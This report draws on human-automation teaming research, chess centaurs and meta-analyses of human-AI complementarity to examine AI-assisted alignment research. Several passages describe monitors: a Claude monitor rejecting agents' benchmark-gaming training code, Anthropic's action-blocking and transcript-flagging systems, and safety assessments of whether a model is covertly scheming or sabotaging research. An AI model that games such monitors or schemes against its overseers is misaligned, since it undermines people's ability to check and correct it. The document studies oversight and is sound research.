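# What human-automation teaming research predicts about AI-assisted alignment research

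## What AI-assisted alignment research is and what studies of human-automation teams measure

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Researchers increasingly do this work with help from the systems they study. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now search the literature, write code and run experiments for hours with little direction.

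Human-automation research is much older than AI-assisted alignment research. Psychologists and engineers in the field study people who share a task with a machine, such as pilots with autopilots, doctors with diagnostic software, and chess players with chess engines. They measure whether the person and the machine do better together than either does alone, when people stop checking the machine's work, and how people's skills change. Their evidence bears on alignment research because a researcher reading an AI-written experiment report has to decide how much to rely on it, roughly as a doctor does with a program's diagnosis.

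### An alignment project, stage by stage

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to stop small language models from misbehaving in ten ways, one at a time. They worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their project on deception, a fair example of AI-assisted alignment research, used Gemma-2-2B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

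People chose the question by picking failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. They defined each failure as a specific behaviour. They defined deception as the model stating something it knows to be false when someone pressures it.

People also designed the test. Nobody can measure honesty directly, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or scenarios with a scoring rule. For each failure Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks to improve on, and hid one more to see whether an improvement carried over to new material. Three general tests (of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions) served to catch repairs that made the model less capable. On each safety benchmark they computed how much of the possible improvement a repair achieved:

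closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale with a ceiling of 1 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. With fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is only about 0.43, so doing well on two benchmarks does little to offset a poor result on the third. A person has to choose the type of mean and the set of benchmarks, and a different choice of either could change which model ranks first.

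Agents carried out the next steps. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and responding to the results. Four agents surveyed earlier methods. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each ranked a few candidate repairs, wrote a short paper on the one it ranked highest before any results were in, and wrote the training code. A separate Claude monitor read that code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method was used to train Gemma for about 30 minutes on a single processor. An evaluator scored the outcome, and the agent started again with the new score in its notes. In the deception run, the agents produced 163 methods within the 48-hour limit.

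The agents and the researchers both interpreted results. The agents used each score to decide what to try next. The researchers selected whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark, tried it on a model 4.5 times as large, and ran Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations over several turns. Chen and colleagues caution that such evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

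The last stage of an alignment project is deciding whether a model is safe to release, a decision that wasn't needed here but is needed for a company's newest model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call the product of this stage an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Its writers must judge how much each proxy reveals about real behaviour and how many of the supporting studies rely on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could be convincing but wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

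The division of labour in the deception project matches what they describe as an early stage of automation. Agents optimise against metrics, build test environments and monitor outputs, while people set the targets and put the safety assessment together. In the later stage they sketch, agents would also invent new metrics and lines of research and increasingly draft the assessments. People would then act more like a funding body that reviews the results of a grant.

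The number of hours an AI saves is a poor measure of how much of the research has been delegated to it. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described forming hypotheses and planning as vital, but said these took up a fairly small part of a project's time compared with coding and debugging. An agent that takes over the coding can therefore save researchers most of their hours while still leaving them most of the consequential judgements.

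### Speeding up research and judging other AI

The deception project used AI for two jobs. Agents proposed and trained repairs to speed up research, and a monitor read the agents' code to help people judge what the agents had done. The monitor's job was a form of oversight, which means judging a system's outputs or behaviour in order to train, approve or correct it. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge systems they could not judge unaided.

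Research assistants and oversight assistants fail in different ways. A research agent with a bad idea usually wastes some computing time, provided somebody notices the idea is bad. When an oversight assistant misses a problem, the step meant to catch problems has failed. Researchers would also measure the two differently, using output per hour or per dollar for research help and the share of correct verdicts for oversight help.

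In practice, using AI to do research creates demand for AI to check it. Chen and colleagues required the short papers because the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. A laboratory that speeds up its research tenfold has ten times as much to check, and will probably use AI to do the checking.

### From a proposal to working agents

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that alignment researchers should aim for a minimal viable product, meaning a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. People might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but they could use this system to align more capable successors. Leike conceded that such a system might speed up AI development in general even more than alignment research. The proposal assumed that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it,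 so a person could pick the best from a hundred or a million machine-made suggestions. Studies of pilots and doctors are most relevant to this assumption, because they too spend much of their time evaluating what a machine has produced.

By December of that year the company's plans included both uses of AI. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, listed AI-assisted human evaluation and automated alignment research as separate items. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core problem within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan was to use scalable oversight to give the automated researcher a training signal on tasks that people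 find hard to evaluate. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, described building a trustworthy AI researcher first and then solving the rest of the problem.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where AI agents were put to work on alignment research in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise systems smarter than themselves. Results are easy to score on a scale from 0 (the strong model does no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers). The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from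 generating and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

The deception project followed in August, and one part of it comes close to what Leike originally described. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The older hope of handing over all alignment research is further off. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay that uses Leike's product as its milestone, describes "conceptual alignment research" as the part that people would automate later, with help from the other kinds of alignment research.

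### Stages and levels of automation

Researchers have studied teams of people, mostly military ones, since the 1950s, and have treated machines as possible teammates for several decades. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military uses in mind, traces much of the work on automation to supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, watches whether the machine is proceeding normally, and steps in when it is not. Running a team of AI research agents is much like this. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools" because he thinks calling machines teammates misleads users about what they can do. Here, "team" means only that a person and a machine contribute to the same result.

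Researchers commonly describe what the machine does in such a pair by splitting the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out this scheme in 2000. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, picks up signals from nearby aircraft, works out whether any of them is on a dangerous course, and tells the pilot to climb or descend. On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre, though on some newer ones the autopilot can do it.

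Each stage can be automated to a different level. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, carries out that option if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. A machine can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another, so a job rarely has a single level of automation.

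Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows why the stages need separate treatment. In September 2026 the company released figures on its internal use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, one monitoring system inspects actions before agents carry them out and blocks or adjusts the dangerous ones. In that system, software performs all four stages. Another system reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. People still decide those cases, but software has already chosen which transcripts they see, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. A study that measured only the quality of the reviewers' decisions would miss most of what could go wrong.

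Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a newer scale specific to AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the work. IT之家 reports that when Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. These figures are only a rough guide to alignment research, because Claude models supplied the ratings and the index covers AI development broadly. The scale also rates whole tasks without separating the four stages,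 and it doesn't measure how useful the human approval at level 4 is.

### Human alone, machine alone, team

A proper study of a human-machine pair needs to measure three things on the same cases: how well the person does alone (H), how well the machine does alone (M), and how well they do together (T). Augmentation means that T is greater than H, whether or not the team beats the machine. Complementarity is stricter and requires that T be greater than both H and M. If a researcher alone judges 70 of 100 experiments correctly and a model alone judges 80 correctly, the team achieves augmentation by judging more than 70 correctly, but complementarity only by judging more than 80 correctly.

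- If they judge 75 correctly together, that is augmentation without complementarity.
- If they judge 85 correctly together, it is both.

In the first case, a study that left out the machine-alone measurement would report a success, since the model's help raised the score from 70 to 75, even though the model alone would have scored 80. The opposite omission is also common. The National Academies committee complained that research programmes focused on AI systems' independent performance tend to neglect what a system must contribute to a team. It also judged that teams will perform better only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and take control in time.

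Which of the two standards matters depends on the job. If the aim is to find good training methods quickly, complementarity is the right test, because a person who lowers the team's score below the machine's own hinders the work. In oversight, a company that does not yet know whether it can trust a model has reason to keep a person in charge of the verdict, even at some loss of accuracy. It would then mainly want to know whether AI help improves that person's judgment.

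### Why chess, aviation and medicine

Most of the useful evidence comes from three fields, each of which makes something measurable that alignment research does not.

Chess provides the clearest measure of team performance because every game has a result, and ratings put people, engines and mixed teams on one scale. Engines also went from weaker than good players to far stronger within a few decades, so researchers can study the same kind of partnership as the skill gap changes. But chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a bad plan eventually loses. By contrast, flaws in a safety assessment may not be discovered until after the model is released.

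Pilots have long used automation that rarely fails. Researchers can insert a failure into a simulated flight at a chosen moment and record who notices and how fast, and accident investigations supply cases from real flights. Aviation is therefore the best field for studying attention and how people maintain manual skills. It is less useful for studying how people judge new ideas. A pilot knows what normal flight looks like and has trained to fly by hand, but a researcher reviewing an unfamiliar training method may not know what a correct result would look like.

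Medicine comes closest to oversight, because software advises experts who remain responsible for the decision. A radiologist and a program can read the same scans separately and together, which gives all three measurements, and a biopsy or later follow-up often provides the right answer. Most of these aids address a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and produce a score or a mark on the image, whereas a language model can produce pages of argument. The medical studies also depend on cases where the right answer eventually became known, and alignment researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is scheming.

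## When a human and an AI together can beat either alone

In the earlier example, the researcher judges 70 of 100 experiments correctly and the model judges 80 correctly. Whether the pair can judge more than 80 correctly depends on which reports each gets wrong and whether the researcher can tell whose verdict to trust on each report.

### Counting the cases

Say that every report is either sound or flawed, and that the researcher and the model each reach a verdict before seeing the other's. These are invented results for the 100 reports:

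| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher right | 62 | 8 |
| Researcher wrong | 18 | 12 |

The 8 reports on which only the researcher is right are the opportunity, the cases where a person could improve on the model. The 18 on which only the model is right are the risk, because the team loses them whenever it follows the researcher. (Experiments on assisted oversight, discussed further on, measure the opportunity on real tasks.)

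Routing means deciding case by case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. A perfect router picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it, so here it would score 62 + 18 + 8 = 88. No router can get the other 12 right, because the human and the AI gave the same wrong verdict.

Real teams do worse than a perfect router. If the team starts from the model's verdicts, the researcher can change the score in only two ways, by correcting a wrong verdict or by spoiling a right one:

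team accuracy = AI accuracy + AI errors the human corrects − right AI answers the human spoils

When the team only routes, every correction comes out of the opportunity and every spoiled answer out of the risk. Let *c* be the share of the opportunity that the researcher corrects and *s* the share of the risk that the researcher spoils. The team beats the model when

*c* × opportunity > *s* × risk

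A researcher who corrects half of the 8 wrong verdicts adds 4 right ones. The team then beats the model only if the researcher wrongly overturns fewer than 4 of the 18 right verdicts, or fewer than 22%. The team scores 81 if the researcher wrongly overturns 3 of them, but 78 if the researcher overturns 6, which is worse than the 80 the model scores alone.

The risk exceeds the opportunity by the model's lead over the researcher (18 − 8 = 80 − 70), so a larger lead makes the condition harder to meet. Here the risk is 2.25 times the opportunity, so for the team to beat the model alone, the researcher must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule the model in a disagreement when it is wrong as when it is right. A researcher who cannot tell these situations apart and overrules the model in half of all disagreements corrects 4 verdicts and spoils 9. The team then scores 75, midway between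 the two solo scores. Such a researcher could overrule the model more or less often, but the team would still score between 70 and 80.

If the human is the stronger party, the same arithmetic applies with the roles swapped, and the team has to adopt the AI's right answers without adopting too many of its wrong ones. Exchanging arguments can also do more than routing, since it may reveal something neither party had noticed and so correct some of the 12 shared errors.

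### Errors that overlap

The possible gain from teaming depends on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap. In the next table, the solo scores stay at 70 and 80 and only the overlap changes.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only human right | Only AI right | Both right | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| What chance would produce | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 94 |
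| The example above | 12 | 8 | 18 | 62 | 88 |
| Complete | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

In the last row, the researcher misses everything the model misses, so even a perfect router cannot improve on the model. A company might therefore do better to give its reviewers a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes than they do.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the overlap between human and machine mistakes in image recognition. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same 4,800 images. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, and to estimate the correlation in confidence within each pair. It was about 0.4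 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Because people and networks made different mistakes, adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was the less accurate of the two.

Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair, made up of a person and a network, as complementary if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from beating each member alone. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. The team calculated that uncorrelated errors would allow a larger gap in accuracy, but the gap would still be limited.

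Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted images, a person and a network together got 63.6% right when the formula used only their two answers. Adding the network's confidence raised this to 70.7%, and then adding the person's rating raised it to 72.2%. If a person hesitantly answers "bear" and a network classifies the image as "dog" with near certainty, the ratings can help the formula choose between them.

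In this experiment, a formula combined the human and machine judgments, so no person had to decide whether to trust a machine. The researchers had first fitted the formula to images with known answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the approach to language models. It derives a model's confidence from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and, like the earlier formula, estimates the correlation between human and machine judgments from data.

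### Why calibration is not enough

Such data would still be needed even if both parties reported their confidence honestly and accurately. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the reports it gives an 80% chance of being sound are sound. Calibration doesn't show which of two calibrated parties to follow when they disagree.

Another invented example has 100 reports in two halves of 50. In the first half, the model gives every report an 80% chance of being sound, and 40 are. The researcher looks more closely and gives 40 of the reports a 90% chance of being sound, and 36 are. The researcher gives the other 10 a 60% chance of being flawed, and 6 are. In the second half they swap roles, and the model makes the finer distinction. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each judges 82 of the 100 reports correctly.

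If the team follows whichever party is more confident, it scores 80, which is lower than either party alone. The two disagree on 20 reports, and each time the more confident party is 80% sure the report is sound, while the other is 60% sure it is flawed. But 12 of those 20 reports are flawed. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Following whoever suspects a flaw would have scored 84, but nobody could know that from the probabilities without checking how earlier disagreements turned out.

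*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts does worse than the least accurate party in some situation, unless the rule practically always follows the same party. This happens because a probability can be correct on average but badly wrong among the cases where the other party disagrees.

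The theorem has one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is always right, so the team can safely follow it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Otherwise a team needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers relate to the truth. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can ensure a person and an algorithm err independently, so they favour collecting the data.

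The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not predict how an average team will do. It does show that reviewers of AI-written research would need a set of past disagreements whose right answers they know, which is hard to get in alignment research.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they found 74 that qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed each comparison as an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

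On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members, with *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show complementarity. They did show augmentation, meaning that they did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

The gain over people alone is less impressive than it looks. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that participants in many studies could have improved simply by always following a more accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to get published, but no such signs for the comparison with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

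Teams outperformed both members when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, which helps explain the negative average.

An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, included in the analysis, shows the reversal within a single design. Participants saw a case and an AI's prediction, and sometimes a description of the AI's accuracy on that type of case. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy stayed the same across tasks.

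| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the participants changed the AI's correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected its errors, which left accuracy 4 percentage points below the AI's own. On birds, their changes raised accuracy 17 points above the AI's. The AI was wrong in 27% of the bird cases, so the participants must have corrected well over half of its errors.

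This reversal may arise because the person made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems studied. The arithmetic of routing can't explain it, because it treats the two parties alike. A router that can't tell whom to trust scores between the human alone and the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust their own judgement and when to trust the AI's. If they are right, a reviewer whom the model has overtaken has fewer errors left to catch and is worse at recognising them.

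The kind of task mattered too. When teams had to choose among options or give a number, they did worse on average than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in routine detail, whereas in most decision experiments both did the whole task and the person then picked an answer. In alignment research, drafting an experiment plan is closer to a creation task, and judging whether the results support the conclusion is a decision task.

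A less encouraging possible explanation for the results on creative tasks is that the AI systems of the time were poor at open-ended work, so people were the stronger party on these tasks too. The figures from Vaccaro and colleagues are consistent with this, since teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creative tasks but by only 0.22 on decisions. However, they tested each characteristic separately, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

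Neither explanations of the AI's output nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found a similar result for explanations. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59, but the difference between advice with and without explanations was only 0.07, which could easily be chance.

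Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would classify each one. The model handled the images on which its confidence in itself was higher than in the person, and passed the rest to the person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The model had learned from data which images each was better at classifying, an approach consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues. (The section on medical decision aids covers dividing cases between radiologists and software.) But dividing the work does not guarantee a gain. In another of the three experiments, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote unaided.

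### Older systems and simpler tasks

Most of these experiments were very different from a researcher reviewing a language model's work. Of the 370 effect sizes, 336 came from decision tasks and only 34 from creative tasks. In 65 cases, the experimenters staged the AI's output instead of using a working system. The losses were concentrated among simple statistical models (*g* = −0.59), while the average for deep learning systems was close to zero (−0.02).

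Later studies also had better results. The average effect was −0.56 for studies from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the studies from 2022–23 show no overall effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing studies to bring out complementarity.

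Between 2020 and 2022, teams' gain over people alone barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.58. Compared with the AI alone, however, teams went from doing slightly worse (−0.21) to doing much better (0.82). This pattern would fit if the later experiments happened to use tasks on which the AI was weaker, so people had probably not become better at working with AI.

Results also varied widely between experiments. When comparing teams with the better of the human or AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost 98% of the variation to something other than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform.

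Another weakness is that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn where the AI tended to fail, which a router needs to know. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out which of their answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only 10 of the 74.

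In studies that gave people both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, teams tended to beat both the human and the AI working alone (*g* = 0.30). In studies that gave explanations without feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they see how the cases turn out. The evidence is thin, however. The positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so another difference between the studies could explain the results.

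If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2024 average understates how well human-AI teams perform when people soon learn whether their judgments were correct. It may be roughly accurate for much of alignment oversight, where a reviewer who approves a subtly flawed analysis may never learn of the flaw.

### Later studies with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, with almost none of the same studies. As of October 2026, it covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments shrank the loss to −0.20.

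The switch to generative AI has not changed the main finding, and the near-zero results of 2022–23 were not the start of a lasting improvement. The loss is somewhat larger than in the older studies, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have become worse. The AI did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well on creative tasks. Teams that divided the work between human and AI did better against both standards, a pattern the earlier analysis had too few cases to establish. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

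These patterns are correlations. The figure for complementarity is based on only the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI alone, because the rest can show augmentation but not complementarity. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

The study was itself AI-assisted. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company re-examine random samples. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes among the numbers extracted from 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. This is the same problem of overlap, here between two models, so their agreement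 is weaker evidence than it appears.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI, found that their output became slightly more alike in meaning. Scoring each piece of work separately would not show this, because each person's work may improve while the group covers a narrower range of ideas. If many alignment researchers developed their ideas with the same few models, the field could find fewer new approaches. The researchers' mistakes might also overlap more, leaving them less able to correct one another.

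### Complementarity as a standard

All of these averages count every error equally. A referee objected to this in an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people keep a human involved in bail decisions or radiology mainly because they worry about rare, serious errors, and that a measure of average performance misses the benefit of preventing them. Vaccaro and her co-authors accepted the point, and in the published version they recommend measures that weight errors by severity. They also say that improvement over the human alone is also a suitable standard where the stakes are high.

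Weighting errors by the harm they do can change whether the team beats the model alone. In the earlier example, the researcher corrects 4 of the model's errors but spoils 6 of its right answers, which lowers the score from 80 to 78. The 4 errors might be flawed reports that the model passed, and the 6 spoiled answers might be sound reports that the researcher wrongly rejected. If passing a flawed report does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the researcher has prevented 40 units of harm and caused 6.

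Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity should not be the main standard. They object that it can be established only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a person deciding a case now. It is also purely relative. If a person is right 40% of the time and an AI 45%, a team that reaches 50% has achieved complementarity and is still wrong half the time. Complementarity measures only accuracy, not qualities such as fairness or robustness, and it does not distinguish small gains from large ones or account for the time and effort they took. They add that the concept lacks a theory of how a person and an AI arrive at a joint answer.

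Their repair comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They apply this to the whole arrangement of a person, an AI system and a set procedure for consulting it. Past complementarity is then evidence that the arrangement is reliable, and gives others, such as a patient or a regulator, some reason to accept its next answer. They would also look at how the arrangement behaves under changed conditions, whether the task measures what it is supposed to, and whether the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and documents updates. A team can be reliable without complementarity, for example when the AI is perfect and the person defers to it.

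They also propose subtracting the cost of the collaboration from its benefit:

net gain = (error of the better party − error of the team) − λ × cost

Here λ converts hours or money into units of error, and each institution has to set it. Suppose that on 100 reports a team gets 4 more verdicts right than the model would alone, and the reviewing takes 50 hours. A laboratory willing to spend at most 10 hours to put one verdict right would count those 50 hours as 5 verdicts, so the net gain is 4 − 5 = −1 verdict.

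The repair only partly answers the objection about timing. A track record can guide a decision whose right answer is still unknown, but building one requires earlier cases whose right answers became known. Ferrario and colleagues accept that an updated model or a change in the cases can undermine the record, which is a serious limitation for laboratories that replace their models several times a year. Reviewers could build a record faster by planting known flaws in reports and counting how many the team finds, but that record would cover only the kinds of flaw somebody had thought to plant.

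## What happened to human-computer chess teams as engines improved

Chess can show how human-AI teams change as the machine improves, because players have competed with the help of engines since 1998, while the engines kept getting stronger. Most experiments on human-AI teams can't show this because they pair people with one AI system at one moment.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He then introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine but decides on the moves. He played the first such match against fellow grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3.

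Freestyle chess followed in 2004 with looser rules. Any number of people could form a team and consult whatever they liked within the time limit. The largest freestyle tournaments were the eight PAL/CSS events, which ran online from 2005 to 2008. Players and teams that chose their moves with engines' help became known as centaurs. Grandmasters entered the first event, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won it as team ZackS.

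Kasparov concluded that process had mattered more than strength. Weak players with a good process for using their computers had beaten strong computers, as well as strong players with a worse process. In his 2017 book, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), he credited the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

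This is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The teams differed in their engines, hardware and preparation as well as in their process, and nobody varied one of these while holding the others fixed. Later results don't settle the matter either. The team behind Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, won the second event, and Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the others. These entrants may have won because they understood engines unusually well or because they had the best engines.

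### What a centaur did on a move

A centaur usually began a move by forming a plan, such as trading off a particular piece or attacking on one side of the board. The player then entered candidate moves, and the engine searched them for tactical flaws, meaning short forced sequences that lose a piece or the game. If two engines disagreed, the player could follow each one's preferred line for several moves to see whether either evaluation changed. Often an engine rated two or more moves as equal, and the player chose between them on long-term grounds.

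Krakowski and colleagues describe players doing some of their work before the game, when they chose an engine, adjusted its settings and built the databases it would draw on, sometimes to exploit a known weakness in an opponent's engine.

Players could contribute with little risk by choosing between moves that the engine rated equally. Overruling a machine reduces accuracy whenever the machine was right, as the accuracy identity in the previous section shows, but choosing between equally rated moves doesn't overrule it. The choice does no harm if the ratings are correct, and it may help if the engine has missed a long-term difference. A researcher could likewise choose among experiments that an agent rates as equally promising.

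### Centaurs compared with engines alone

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested whether centaurs played better than the engines of their time. He used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse the games from all eight PAL/CSS events, which gave 850 data points, each covering at least 100 moves by one entrant. He compared these with 849 data points from engines that played alone between 2005 and 2008, half from international computer competitions and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

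Regan measured quality in three ways:

- Move matching is the percentage of moves on which the player chose Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average value lost per move, in pawns, compared with Stockfish's first choice.
- Scaled error adjusts for how far ahead one side is, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions.

Centaurs supplied half of the data, so had they played as well as the engines, they should have taken about half of the top places. They took 8 of the top 10 and 85 of the top 100 on move matching, but slightly under half on the two error measures. The CEGT engines did especially well on those two measures, possibly because they had more time to calculate.

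The measures can disagree because move matching ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 65 of 100 moves and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the other 35, while an engine matches on 60 and loses 0.08 pawns on each of the other 40. The centaur matches more often, but its average error is larger, at 0.035 pawns per move compared with the engine's 0.032. A few large human errors, such as bad moves made in a hurry, would produce this pattern.

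Move matching may also overstate how well centaurs play. Many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and Stockfish ranks only one of them first. A team that consults several engines will tend to play the move most of them rank first, which Stockfish is likely to rank first too, so the team matches more often without playing better. On the other hand, Regan's analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, less time than the players had, so it could count a sound long-term plan as an error. He argues that even a weaker analyser can detect overall differences in quality. He had also replaced Rybka 3, the engine from his earlier study, because many centaurs had used Rybka themselves.

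Centaurs of that period were therefore about as strong as the best engines, and possibly stronger. Regan's data can't establish complementarity because he did not compare the same engine on the same hardware with and without its human partner.

### Chess skill and centaur skill

Krakowski and colleagues focused on the people who entered centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people choose and tune the engine but do not intervene during play. The researchers collected data from the official tournaments of both kinds held up to 2017, identified 112 of the participants, and added those players' conventional games since 2000.

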